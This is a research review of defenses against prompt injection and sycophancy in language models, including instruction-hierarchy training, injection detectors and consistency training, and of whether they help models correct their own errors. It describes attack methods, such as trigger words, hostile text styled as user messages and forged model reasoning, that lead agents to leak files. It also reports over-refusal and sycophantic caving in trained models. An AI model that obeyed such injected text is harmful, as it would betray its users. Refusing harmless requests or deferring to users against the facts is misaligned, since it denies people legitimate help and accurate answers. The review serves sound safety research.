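The Mistral results are better evidence of a position cue than the rise from 4% to 90% with Llama, though that rise is the most striking result. The Llama prompts put the second question in the field reserved for untrusted data. StruQ trains a model to ignore requests in that field, so the model may have been applying its training correctly, even though the system message asked for both answers. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same instruction block, and refusals still rose steeply.

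Another weakness of the comparison is that, according to the paper's appendix, the scores without a defense came from questions asked one at a time. A follow-up with five questions per prompt avoids this problem. Mistral without a defense answered at a steady rate across all five, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on. At least in Mistral, the training seems to have taught the model to disregard whatever comes later in a prompt.

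The second test used trigger words, which are common in attacks, such as "override". According to the abstract, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but the detailed results are less dramatic for the trained models. Each test prompt contained three trigger words, and the two largest rises, of 40 and 49 percentage points over ordinary harmless prompts, came from separate detectors that screen text before a model reads it. When Li, Yu and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to classify the same prompts, their false alarm rates ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than those of the models without a defense.

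Even in the detectors, the words account for only part of the rise in false alarms. Deleting them from the prompts cut one detector's false alarm rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, but the other's only from 58.5% to 47.7%.

The abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 40% on unfamiliar topics, but the largest drop in average accuracy listed in the paper is 19 points. Even that drop may have little to do with the topics. Five of the six averages match the average scores from the two-question test, so they probably include second questions that the model never answered. On the first MMLU question, where position should not matter, the defended models still lost 8 to 16 points. The paper has no comparison on familiar topics, so fine-tuning could simply have made the models less accurate in general.

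None of these cues would help the model notice an error in its own arithmetic. The training could even make self-correction harder. Llama 3 wrote much shorter responses after StruQ training, and a model that writes out less reasoning has fewer chances to notice a mistake. But some of the drop in length may come only from the model no longer answering the injected instruction.

### False alarms in detectors

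Detectors learn from similar collections of attacks, and researchers have studied their mistakes in more detail, although detectors don't write answers and so have none of their own to correct. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term "over-defense" for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. One example is a question about whether the writer can ignore a warning in some code. On 339 harmless sentences of this kind, four openly available detectors were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

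Li and Liu also found a way to reduce the problem. They fed their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. A single word can't be an attack, so each flag exposed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words and also trained the detector on those. Some newer detectors do well on the same test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports one with no false alarms, although another's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three.

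This kind of repair may not generalize far beyond its training examples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained detectors on extra harmless prompts that looked like attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on similar purpose-written prompts, but many remained on security-related text from public sources. One detector had an F1 above 98% on ordinary test data but still flagged about a third of those public texts.

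Shire and Kim then tried every possible threshold for the detectors they had trained. No threshold kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless public texts. The problem is therefore poor discrimination (a low d′), not just an overcautious threshold.

### Training that is harder to game

Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge to prevent such shortcuts. They kept each instruction easy to follow, so that nearly every failure would be a failure to apply the ranking. The tasks include keeping a number secret, avoiding certain words, following up to six rules at once, and extracting information from a message in a strict format.

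They had programs grade the replies because AI judges make mistakes. In one of their examples, a system message required every reply to be in JSON, a structured data format, and a lower-ranked message asked for a joke in plain text. The model correctly told several jokes in JSON, but the AI judge ruled that the attacker had won.

A second model writes the attacks during training. It proposes a message, checks whether the current version of the model being trained resists it, and revises the message within a fixed number of attempts. As the trained model improves, the attacks have to improve too, so memorising a fixed list of phrases would not be enough. To penalise over-refusal, another group of tasks has the attacker rewrite a harmless request so that it looks forbidden, and the trained model loses the reward if it refuses.

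The table compares GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and o1 is an older OpenAI model.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who could revise their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
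| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model improved even on kinds of attack and conversation that the training had left out, which is hard to explain if it had learned only a few phrases or positions. It also became better at following a safety policy in the system message. With such a policy in place, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% while the model remained helpful. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

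The tasks that penalise over-refusal were essential to keeping the model helpful. When Guo and colleagues left them out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the worse model. Similarly, a developer who looks only at the cave rate can mistake a stubborn model for a discerning one.

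OpenAI's internal tests of conflicting instructions suggest that the model did not fully learn the ranking. Robustness rose by 0.11 when a user contradicted the system message and by 0.12 when a user contradicted the developer, but it stayed at 0.86 when the developer contradicted the system message. A model that had mainly learned to be wary of users, a narrower lesson than OpenAI intended, would show this pattern, but a single set of tests can't establish that this is what happened.

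Guo and colleagues report no measure of sycophancy or self-correction in the main text or appendices. The nearest evidence is accuracy on GPQA and AIME, where catching mistakes during long reasoning should help. Both scores barely changed, so a large change in self-correction seems unlikely. A moderate change could easily go unnoticed, because final accuracy depends on many other skills and AIME has only 30 problems. The lower chat win rate is no more informative, since it could reflect tone, caution or mistakes.

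### Whether the model learns who is speaking

A model that ignores a hostile instruction in a web page may be responding to where the instruction came from or to its resemblance to a familiar kind of attack. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual tests can't distinguish these explanations, because the hostile text always appears in the low-ranked role in both training and testing.

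They separated the two by changing where one sentence appeared in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on instruction-hierarchy data and then gave it system messages with instructions to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They also added a sentence telling it to ignore those limits. In some prompts this sentence came from the user, who had no authority to lift the limits, and in others it was part of the system message.

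| GPT-3.5 | Refusals, sentence in user message | Refusals, sentence in system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 74% |
| After training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Before the training, the model sometimes complied when the system message itself lifted the limits, but afterward it almost never did. The training had made the model less sensitive to where an instruction came from, although instruction-hierarchy training is meant to make it more sensitive.

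To see what a model would learn without any attacks to memorise, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples. In one, the system message is an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical", because the model is supposed to classify the question rather than answer it.

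The model's resistance to attacks improved, but it had learned to tell roles apart by the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model's success rate against one set of attempts to extract its instructions rose from 33% to 96%.

This exposed another shortcut, which was to treat whatever came nearest the beginning of the text as the trusted instruction. On a simple password-checking task, placing a few general sentences before the real instruction cut the model's success from 100% to below 50%. The researchers could also make the model worse at following the system message without adding any words, by changing the position numbers that mark each token's place in the text.

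They could remove this shortcut with more examples as well, but they expected others to appear. They preferred to strengthen the signal that really marks the role, by leaving a large gap between the position numbers of system and user tokens. In Llama 3 trained on the original examples, this raised the success rate against instruction extraction from 33% to 62%, but against another set of attacks only from 33% to 37%. A clearer signal evidently helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

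*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that models infer who is speaking more from style than from role labels, which makes the labels a weak signal. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on identical web text placed under five different role labels, so the probes could learn only what the labels changed. They then put text written like a user's message under the tool label. In four models, the probes still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

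This perception predicts whether an agent follows a hostile request. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the request the same and varied how the surrounding text introduced it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the agent's internal state represented the request as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it represented the request as most like user text.

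The ranking can also fail without the model misjudging the speaker. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible style and format instructions. Some prompts split the pair between the system and user roles, and others put both instructions in the user's message. Moving an instruction to the system role made three models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and made little difference to the other two.

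Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts. A classifier using the model's internal state before it began to reply predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only features of the prompt. Shifting that internal state on four of the conflicts raised the rate at which the model followed the system message from 13% to 53%. Llama can therefore follow either instruction, but it usually follows the user's. Models with such different starting points could learn different things from the same training.

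### Obeying the right source and checking a claim

An instruction hierarchy determines whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's version as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. But a false statement may contain no instruction. The line "The answer is 3" on a web page isn't an instruction, so it removes no response from the set B. A model could apply the hierarchy perfectly and still tell the user that 1 + 1 makes 3 because it read that on a web page.

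A false claim can mislead a model even when it comes with no instruction for the model to resist. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small Llama, Phi and Qwen models answered questions after reading a passage with a planted false answer. When they gave an answer at all, they repeated the false one 59.6% of the time, made some other mistake 36.2% of the time, and used their own knowledge to answer correctly only 4.3% of the time. With the correct passage, they had answered between 53% and 73% of the same questions correctly. Nobody had trained these models against injection, so the experiment can't show whether such training would have helped.

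Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance toward the source of a message from vigilance toward its content. Training a model to rank roles teaches it the first kind but almost none of the second, which could also catch the model's own errors.

None of these studies tested whether the training changes how much a model trusts its own turns, so what follows is an inference. The simplest possibility is that this trust stays the same, because the ranking leaves out the assistant role and the reward doesn't depend on the model's earlier claims.

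The training could also increase a model's trust in its own text. If the model learns to distinguish outside text from its own more sharply, it may become suspicious only of outside text and trust its own more. Tsui's steering experiment gives a reason to expect this. Llama corrected more of the errors in its own turn when its internal state was moved toward the state for a user's error, so training that pushes those two states further apart might lead a model to correct fewer of its own errors.

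*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* shows that a model can trust what it takes to be its own reasoning even when that reasoning is absurd. When attackers' text imitated a model's reasoning closely enough for the model to take it as its own, the attack succeeded about as often with an absurd justification (60%) as with a plausible one (63%). The paper treats a model's trust in its own reasoning as something to preserve, because that trust makes the reasoning useful. A defense that let the model reliably tell whose reasoning it was reading would help it reject imitations, but would give it no new reason to question an equally bad step in its real reasoning.

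The same paper also contains an argument for the opposite outcome. If a model learns to be suspicious of fake reasoning but can't tell it from its own, it has to distrust its own reasoning too. This would be a kind of transfer from inputs to oneself. Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 result makes it a little more plausible, because in that case the model's learned suspicion spread from the user's messages to the system's.

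But a model in this position would be reacting to how the text sounds, so it would doubt correct steps as readily as faulty ones. It would accept less of its own reasoning without getting better at spotting errors. The effect should also shrink as developers make models better at recognising who is speaking, so better security could remove what little self-skepticism the training had produced.

Researchers could distinguish these outcomes with fairly little effort, because OpenAI has released the IH-Challenge data. They could train an open-weight model on it and a control model on the same tasks without the conflicting instructions. If the training increases a model's trust in itself, the trained model should correct fewer errors in its own turn than the control does, but just as many in the user's turn. If the training makes the model more suspicious of all text, it should challenge more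 of its own answers than the control does, whether they are right or wrong.

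## Does training against misleading users protect a model from its own wrong answers?

On the best evidence available, training against misleading users protects a model a little from its own wrong answers. When researchers trained GPT-3.5 to ignore the answers that users suggested, it also became somewhat less likely to stand by a wrong answer planted in its own turn. This effect was much smaller than the effect on its tendency to follow users' suggestions. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and later studies of newer ones either did not make this comparison or do not report enough detail to interpret it.

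Training against misleading users may also protect a model less from natural errors than from planted ones. Most of this training teaches a model to answer as if the misleading text were absent. A model that disregards its own mistake and answers the question afresh can easily repeat the mistake.

### Training a model to ignore a suggestion

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading addition as it would without the addition. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and stored its replies, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only an answer. They then added to each question a user's remark favouring one option, such as "I think the answer is (B)", and fine-tuned the model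 to give its stored reply to the altered question. The training set had 10,000 of these question-and-reply pairs, with the remark worded in dozens of ways, and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

The method needs no correct answers, which makes it easier to apply but limits what it can teach. Between 59% and 91% of the model's reasoned answers were right, depending on where the questions came from, so the stored replies included some mistakes. The researchers also chose at random which option the user favoured, so the user was sometimes right. Whenever the user was right and the stored reply was wrong, the training rewarded the model for repeating its mistake. It never rewarded the model for checking which of the two answers was better.

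To measure the effect, Chua and colleagues used a biased reasoning rate:

biased reasoning rate = share choosing a given wrong answer with the misleading text − share choosing it without that text

Before training, when a user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 chose it 35.5% of the time. It chose the same answer 12.5% of the time when nobody had suggested it, so the suggestion raised the rate by 23 percentage points.

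They also trained a control model on the same amount of text, using GPT-3.5's replies to the unaltered questions. The table gives results for six kinds of misleading prompt, only the first of which appeared in training. All the test questions come from datasets not used in training.

| What could mislead the model | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
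| The user asks "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The user's solved examples include the same question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The model's own turn contains a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The two options under comparison swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Two rows use simpler measures. The figure for "Are you sure?" is the cave rate, because that test includes only questions the model first answered correctly. The figure for swapped options is how often the model changed its answer when only the order of the options changed.

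### From the user's turn to the model's own

The fourth row shows the result of the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of transfer. Chua and colleagues inserted a wrong answer as the model's reply, then had the user ask for an explanation and a final answer. Training on users' suggestions alone cut the model's bias toward this planted error from 33% to 25%, while the control stayed at 32%. The difference from the control was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so some transfer occurred.

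In the third row, the prompt also contained a wrong answer to the question the model had to answer, but this answer was among the user's solved examples. Before training, the two errors misled GPT-3.5 at similar rates, 36% and 33%. After training, the user's error misled it 10% of the time and its own error 25%. The role label may not explain the whole gap, because the formats also differ: one error is in a list of examples and the other is in a chat reply. But a model that had learned to check any claim, wherever it appeared, should have improved by similar amounts in both cases.

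The simplest explanation for the transfer is that GPT-3.5 learned to go back to the question and pay less attention to whatever else in the conversation favoured an answer. Answering afresh led it away from planted wrong answers and usually back to its own first answer when that was right. This requires no judgement about whether the earlier answer was any good. Stubbornness can't explain the transfer, because a model that had merely learned to stick to its earlier answers would do better on "Are you sure?" but worse on an error planted in its own turn, and GPT-3.5 improved on both.

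The transfer did not depend on the model learning to imitate any false starts and corrections in the stored reasoning. Chua and colleagues also trained a version in which the target for every altered question was an answer without reasoning. Its bias toward the planted error was about 27%, nearly as low as in the main experiment.

It is much less certain how far the result extends to ordinary self-skepticism. In the planted-error test, the user told the model not to anchor on its previous response, so the test measures whether a model can set an answer aside when told to. A model rereading its own work usually gets no such reminder.

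Accuracy also rose less than bias fell. After training, the model chose the planted answer 8.7 percentage points less often, but its accuracy rose only from 43.0% to 46.1%, which could be due to chance. On balance, most of the answers that moved away from the planted option did not become correct. The same model answered about 59% of the questions correctly when there was no planted error.

### Where the training did not carry over

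The weak result on arguments probably matters more for self-correction than the result on the planted answer, because a model's natural errors usually come with supporting reasoning, whereas the planted error was a single letter. When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, training reduced the bias only from 67% to 59% and raised accuracy only from 13.5% to 18.2%. Chua and colleagues suggest that a bare suggestion anchors the model on one option, while an argument gives it faulty steps to copy. If so, learning to disregard a suggested option would do little to stop the model from copying faulty steps.

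They saw the same copying with the model's own reasoning. In the "Are you sure?" test, they had GPT-3.5 give its first answer without reasoning because it changed its answer much less often when it reasoned first. They attribute this to the model repeating its original argument. That was harmless in this test, where the original argument was right, but it would preserve the error if the argument were wrong. Training against bare suggestions gives little reason to expect the model to stop repeating its own wrong arguments.

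A different limit appeared when the model had to say which of two pieces of writing was better. In about half the cases, its verdict changed when the options were swapped, and training changed this no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues point out that this prompt contains no misleading text that a model could learn to ignore. The training also did not make the model's answers more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. They varied slightly more than before, as did the control's.

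These failures suggest that the model learned to discount statements about which answer is right, rather than a habit of checking. What it learned was still broader than ignoring one fixed phrase, because it carried over to solved examples and even to black squares placed next to a wrong option. Varied wording was important for this generality. Training on a single version of the user's remark reduced the average bias on the untrained kinds of prompt by 20%, compared with 37% for the full training and 12% for the control.

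The training taught the model what to disregard without teaching it why, and the model also began to discount some text that it should have followed. One group of tasks required it to copy a user's words exactly, including small mistakes, or otherwise go along with something that looked wrong. Its accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues think it had started to ignore instructions that merely seemed misleading.

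### A wrong answer in an earlier turn

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared users' errors with models' own errors more systematically and on newer models. The title refers to bad material in a conversation drawing a model toward a narrow set of answers. In one set-up, the user adds a wrong answer to the question. In the other, the conversation shows the model giving that answer in one or more earlier turns, and the user asks the question again. Nobody tells the model that anything is wrong.

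One of their results seems to show that models defer to themselves more than to users. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to agree or disagree with 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track employees. They found each model's usual position and then put the opposite one into the conversation. The models switched to it in 28% of their responses when it appeared as their own earlier view, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. When the conversation included no earlier view, the models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time.

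But the comparison was uneven, because the model's supposed view appeared in two earlier turns while the user stated theirs once. Nam and colleagues found elsewhere that repeating an error makes it more influential, so repetition could explain some or all of the gap. The gap also varied between models. GPT-4.1 switched almost equally often in the two cases (21% and 20%), while Gemini switched 23% of the time when the view was presented as its own and 9% when it was presented as the user's.

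Their tests of three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions offer a fairer comparison. One condition used a single wrong answer in one earlier turn. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No error | One error in the model's turn | Five errors in the model's turns | One error from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
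| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

In all three models, a single error by the user did more damage than a single error by the model. This doesn't contradict the self-correction blind spot, because Tsui's models had to continue the turn that contained the error. Here the user asks the question again, so the model starts a new turn and can reconsider. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's own error is most dangerous while the model is still writing the same reply, or after it has repeated the error several times.

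### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training the same three small models on multiple-choice questions with wrong answers planted in the conversation. They rewarded the models for reaching the right answer anyway. The comparison models had the same reinforcement learning without the planted errors. The tests included question sets that were not used in training.

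| Average accuracy with planted errors | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors in the model's turns | 41% | 56% |
| One error from the user | 33% | 52% |

The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 43% for the model's errors and 60% for the user's. Its detailed results match the 60% but give only about 38% for the model's errors. One strange result also inflates the 60% figure. When the user supplied a wrong answer, ordinary training reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy on one collection from 72% to 14%, so the improvement there is measured against a model that training had damaged. Without that result, the average improvement is 48%. Most of the gain came from questions about social situations, and Qwen3, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on questions of logic and science.

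The paper does not show that the improvement on the model's own planted errors is transfer from training on users' errors. Nam and colleagues never state whose errors each model saw in training, and their training appendix lists only technical settings such as learning rates. Some or all of the models may have practised on errors in the assistant's turns, in which case the gain shows only that practice works. Nam and colleagues do not identify any result as coming from a model trained only on users' errors and tested on its own, which is the experiment needed to test for transfer. That experiment would take few resources to run with the same data.

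The design also makes it hard to tell what the models learned. Every planted answer was wrong, so a model could improve without any knowledge of the subject by avoiding whichever option the conversation already contained. Ruling out one of four options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

In at least one result, the model looks like it learned to avoid the planted answer without checking it. After training with planted errors, Gemma answered 14% of the GPQA science questions correctly when it saw them alone, and 34% when the conversation contained a wrong answer repeated three times. A model that was only resisting the error should do no better with it than without it. The planted error may have helped by ruling out an option, or the earlier turns may have shown Gemma how to format its answer. The second explanation is plausible because 14% is well below chance. Neither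 explanation involves checking the answer. Planting some correct answers would have exposed the shortcut, because a model that avoided them too would have lost accuracy. Chua and colleagues were less open to this problem because their random suggestions were sometimes right.

### Recovery is easier than self-correction

Nam and colleagues also tested their models on natural errors. They let each model answer a question, asked it again with its own answer still in the conversation, and then asked a third time. The table compares the two kinds of reinforcement learning on GPQA and SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations.

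| Model and questions | Ordinary training: one attempt | Three attempts | With planted errors: one attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 29.8% | 40.9% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GPQA | 20.7% | 26.8% | 14.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 46.5% | 53.0% | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SocialIQA | 69.9% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SocialIQA | 49.6% | 66.7% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
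| Qwen3 4B, SocialIQA | 72.4% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 75.9% |

After three attempts, planted-error training led ordinary training by 0 to 2 points in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Gemma's 8-point lead on GPQA, where its first attempt was worse than under ordinary training. This version of GPQA has 198 questions, so one point is about two questions. The large gains on planted errors therefore mostly disappeared when the errors were natural.

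Even the small gains may not be self-correction. Accuracy never fell with additional attempts in any of the 30 combinations of model, training and questions that Nam and colleagues tested. That would be surprising if the figures measured how often the latest answer was right, because models sometimes abandon right answers when they reconsider. The figures may instead count a question as solved once any attempt gets it right. If so, a model could score well just by giving a different answer each time, even if it couldn't identify the right one.

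Nam and colleagues explain the disappointing result by separating recovery from self-correction. A model recovers if it answers as well with a bad conversation as without one. To correct itself, it must also solve a problem it has just failed to solve. They argue that a model's own mistakes mislead it, and that the problem may be too hard for it even without them.

Their explanation holds up, and a short calculation shows that the gap arises even when no problem is beyond the model. Let p be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly from scratch, and suppose that training has made it recover perfectly, so that earlier answers have no influence on it. If the experimenters plant errors on randomly chosen questions, it corrects a share of them equal to its average accuracy, E[p]. Its natural errors, however, fall mostly on questions where p is low. A fresh attempt corrects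 a share of them equal to

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

which is never larger than E[p]. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. It would correct 50% of planted errors but only 18% of its own, although it ignores both kinds equally well.

The limit is stricter in Nam and colleagues' repeated attempts because the models always wrote the most probable next token, so the same input always produced the same reply. A model that completely ignored its earlier answer would give that answer again, and three attempts would be no better than one. Training that fully achieved its aim would therefore rule out self-correction. To fix a natural error under those conditions, a model has to use its earlier answer, for example by looking for the step that went wrong.

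The same limit applies to consistency training, which trains the model to give the reply it would have given without the misleading input. Both methods can undo the harm done by a misleading answer, including one attributed to the model itself, but neither gives the model a way to find the fault in an answer it would naturally produce.

If a model's earlier mistakes strongly mislead it, removing that influence should have helped at least a little more than it did. Either a model's own errors add little to the difficulty of the questions, or resistance to planted errors doesn't extend to the model's own. Researchers could tell which by taking a question that a model sometimes gets right, collecting one of its wrong answers, and planting the identical answer in a second conversation where the model had not produced it. The question would be equally hard in both conversations, so any difference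 would come from who wrote the error.

### Newer forms of consistency training

Later work has applied consistency training to stronger models, but has not repeated Chua and colleagues' test with a wrong answer in the model's own turn. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for instance as role-play, so that the model complies when it would normally refuse. Irpan and colleagues treated jailbreaks and sycophancy as the same kind of failure, because in both cases added text changes a response that would otherwise be good.

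Besides training on stored replies, they introduced activation consistency training, which acts on the model's internal states while it reads the prompt. For each pair of prompts, the training reduces

average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the model's internal state at a given layer and token, h₀ is the same state in the original model, and the average is over all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share. The model thus learns to process these tokens as if the misleading text had not come before them.

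Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Gemma 3 4B avoided the user's wrong answer 62% of the time before training, 74% after training on replies and 73% after training on internal states. Gemini started at 86%, so it had less room to improve. It reached 89% after training on replies and barely changed, at about 87%, after training on internal states.

These similar scores came from different internal changes. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on replies, its internal states on the two prompts moved further apart, even as its answers became more alike. Two models can therefore be equally resistant to users for different reasons, and they may treat their own errors differently. Activation training applies only to the prompt, so it seems less likely than training on replies to change how a model treats its own words within a reply, but nobody has tested this.

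The researchers trained models against sycophancy and jailbreaks separately, and reported results for each model only on the problem it was trained for and on general measures. So the paper doesn't show whether resistance carries over from one kind of misleading user to another, let alone from users to the model itself. The jailbreak results do show how easily such training can make a model reluctant to answer in general. After training on replies, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 68% to 3%, but the share of harmless requests Gemini answered also fell, from 98% to 73%, on a set worded to look harmful.

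Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on stored replies leads models to memorise the surface form of the training data. In their alternative, the model writes its own reply to the misleading prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then scores each token of that reply. For token yₜ, the score is

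δₜ = log P(yₜ | misleading prompt, earlier tokens) − log P₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the frozen copy. A large positive value marks a token that the model found natural only because of the misleading text, such as the start of a sentence deferring to the user. Training makes such tokens less likely.

Three models adopted a user's wrong answer at an average rate of 15.4% before training, 11.2% after training on stored replies and 8.1% after training with the new method. The evidence for the memorisation claim comes mainly from jailbreaks. The two methods did about equally well against a fixed set of attacks, but the new method did better when Han and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against each model, blocking about 99% of the attacks. The paper gives two figures for training on stored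 replies, 87% in the abstract and an average of about 95% in the results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Training on stored replies also lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The new method kept the losses to about 7 points. These losses matter for self-correction because a model that has become worse at mathematics is also likely to be worse at finding its own mathematical mistakes, even if it now firmly resists misleading users.

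In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the question is what raises the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt cites "a leading expert" for the wrong option. After training on stored replies, Qwen3 8B recalled the relevant medical study and identified the right answer, but still chose the expert's option. The version trained with the new method gave the right answer. The first version had already found the error and only failed to act on it. When a model makes a natural error, it often hasn't detected anything wrong, so training it to act on the errors it detects wouldn't help.

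The new method might still affect self-correction, because it trains the model on replies that have already begun to go wrong. If a reply starts by deferring to the user, the frozen copy may give a higher score to a continuation that changes course, which would give the model practice at correcting its own mistakes. But the frozen copy reads the faulty opening as its own words, so any leniency toward its own text would affect the scores. Han and colleagues trained separate models against sycophancy and jailbreaks, and their main results don't include tests of one kind of training on the other problem or on errors planted in the model's own turn.

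### Less sycophancy without firmer refusal

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it refuse harmful requests more often. Sycophancy and refusal both involve a user who wants something the model should not give, so generalizing between them is a smaller step than generalizing from users' errors to the model's own.

The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on flattering, uncritical replies while adding a pattern of internal activity associated with such replies. This pattern pushed the models toward flattery, so training did less to build that tendency into their weights. After the researchers removed the added activity, the models were less sycophantic than others trained on the same replies without it. The reduction was 62% in the largest model.

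Refusal hardly changed. The largest model refused direct harmful requests only 2.1% more often (in relative terms) than its ordinarily trained counterpart, and the smallest model refused less often. Adding random patterns of activity could raise refusal just as much, so the small gain may be unrelated to sycophancy.

The result was different when each harmful request came with a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattering replies had greatly weakened refusal under this pressure. Selected versions of the less sycophantic models recovered part of this loss, about 95% of it in the largest model. However, the researchers selected these versions from several strengths of the intervention, so a typical run may recover less.

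The experiment limited how much sycophancy a model learned from bad training data, rather than removing sycophancy from a finished assistant. Still, reduced sycophancy helped mainly when a user was pressing the model to give in, and a model rereading its own wrong answer is usually under no such pressure. If sycophancy training works by weakening the tendency to please users, it doesn't address most natural errors, which have other causes.

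## Does training against sycophancy make a model more discerning or only more stubborn?

Training a model only to resist users usually makes it more stubborn. It keeps more of its right answers when someone objects, but it also rejects more objections that would have corrected its mistakes. Models can become more discerning when the training also includes objections they should accept, although this doesn't work for every model. Experiments that altered models without retraining them suggest that giving in to users and learning from them depend partly on the same components. The two behaviours are much easier to separate when a model can reason before it answers again.

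If learning to resist users makes a model less willing to revise its own answers, transfer is negative. In nearly all of these experiments someone challenges the model, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would notice its mistakes on its own.

### Training with wrong objections only

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some when prompted to be accepting and some when prompted to resist, and the argument continued separately from each one. They scored each reply by counting the right answers in it and in everything that followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. The better reply sometimes kept a right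 answer and sometimes gave up a wrong one.

Resist-only training used only the pairs in which keeping the original answer was better. Persuasion-balanced training used equal numbers of those pairs and pairs in which changing the answer was better. The test used new arguments, half pushing the model from a right answer to a wrong one and half from wrong to right. The last two columns of the table give discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from the reported rates with the earlier formulas, counting every right answer lost as a cave.

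| Model and training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before | 25.3% | 65.6% | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | −0.38 | +0.57 |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 27.1% | 59.2% | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | −0.74 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 0.56 | +0.02 |
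| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.41 | −0.09 |
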